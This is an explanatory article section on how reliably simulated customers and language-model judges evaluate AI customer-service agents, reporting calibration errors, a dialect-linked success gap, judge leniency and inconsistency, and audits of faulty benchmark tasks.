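Seshadri and colleagues also measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent for all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing the same agent with different simulators could therefore report success rates nearly nine points apart.

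The study with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o first played both agent and customer five times per task, and the number of successes set the level, from five for the easiest tasks to none for the hardest. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four tasks with the same agent.

If the simulation were accurate, success with people would follow the same levels. Instead, Americans succeeded in 30.8 percent of attempts at the tasks that always failed in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, they succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time. The researchers summarise such gaps as

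calibration error = sum over levels of (share of attempts at the level × difference between human and simulated success)

where each difference counts as positive. For the American participants as a whole, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error would have appeared even with a perfect simulator, because five attempts are a small sample. An agent that can solve a task 20 percent of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. If the researchers had rerun their simulation, the success rate would probably have risen above zero on the hardest tasks and fallen below 100 percent on the easiest. This effect doesn't readily explain the 21-point gap on the tasks in the middle, although each level has only three tasks.

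In the study, success also differed between White Americans who spoke Standard American English and Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English.

| Age | Standard American English (% successful) | African American Vernacular English (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 |

The 11.2-point gap remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, more often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0 percent of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (25.2 percent). Because the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that wording alone caused the gap. The oldest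 group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figure is especially uncertain. Differences among the young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

The simulated success rate averages 50 percent across the six levels because the researchers chose the tasks to produce that average. This almost exactly matches the rate for speakers of Standard American English but is more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with this simulator would get a fair estimate of its agent's average success with the first group but would not learn that the agent failed the second group more often.

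### What speaks for simulation

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It compared simulated users with people on two tasks, including maths tutoring, and found that simulated and real users produced similar rankings of AI assistants. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators agreed better with human evaluations when they were given a profile of the user.

This result is compatible with the gaps described above. A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's success rate would mislead a company about how well an agent serves its customers, but it wouldn't change the ranking of agents. Zhou's and Seshadri's teams each tested only one agent with people, so neither study shows whether simulators rank agents correctly. In the older challenges, rule-based simulators ranked agents broadly as people did, but with some large errors. An agent that is unusually good at getting details from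 terse customers might well lose its advantage with a talkative simulator.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' data support using simulators. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each kind of customer. On average, the rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from the rate with people by 9.6 percentage points, while the rates with different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. Although GPT-4o wrote very differently from people, it predicted where the agent would succeed almost as well as another group of people did.

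One recommendation is to use simulators for broad comparisons, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This would cost far less than repeating every task with people. In 2024, one attempt at a τ-bench retail task cost about 61 cents for the agent and simulated user combined, so developers could afford to run the full set many times.

### Language models as judges

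A language model can also replace the person who rates a conversation. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the human customers, about the same conversations, and it rated the experience much more highly. Its answers on whether the agent felt human-like were on average 1.11 steps higher than people's, on a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes". It also rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 steps higher, on a scale with five choices. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 steps.

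GPT-5.1's leniency may come partly from having only read the transcripts, while the human customers had just spent several minutes trying to get something done. Human outsiders also often disagree with the people who took part. But errors in the same direction are harder to deal with than ordinary disagreement, because averaging over more conversations doesn't remove them.

Models seem to do better with narrower questions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide whether each participant had played the role properly and answered the survey with care. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 9 of the 11 that a researcher had rejected and accepted 34 of the 40 that the researcher had accepted, for a kappa of 0.6. Human judges often agree less than this on the quality of open conversation, though it is easier to judge whether someone followed instructions. The study kept only conversations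 that GPT-5 had passed, so even its human results depend in part on an automatic judge.

An automatic judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the language model that scores MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 tasks that require outside tools. When it scored identical answers twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the expected answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5 percent off, but it failed answers that were 4 percent off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6 percent off on 40, arithmetical mistakes that an ordinary program would not make.

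Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model write a checking program for each task before any agent attempted it. On 58 airline and bank tasks whose official checks had passed the team's audit, these programs' verdicts agreed with the official ones at a kappa of 0.79. In seven other set-ups, the same model wrote programs with kappas from 0.16 to 0.73, so the results depend heavily on the instructions and materials the model is given.

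A program still can't easily judge whether a reply was clear or a question sensible. *TD-EVAL* (2025) has a language model rate each reply in a task-oriented dialogue and then compare whole dialogues in pairs. The ratings cover whether the reply follows company policy, among other things, so they could catch an agent that records a return without asking for confirmation, an error that τ-bench's comparison of databases misses.

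Kirgis and colleagues used automatic judges more cautiously in their audit of the airline tasks. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full record of each conversation and the expected answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent should have passed. The researchers used the models' answers to narrow the search, then checked the tasks themselves and judged 25 of them faulty. They argue that finding a particular fault in a finished transcript is much easier than conducting the conversation, so a model can help check transcripts even if it would be unreliable as the agent.
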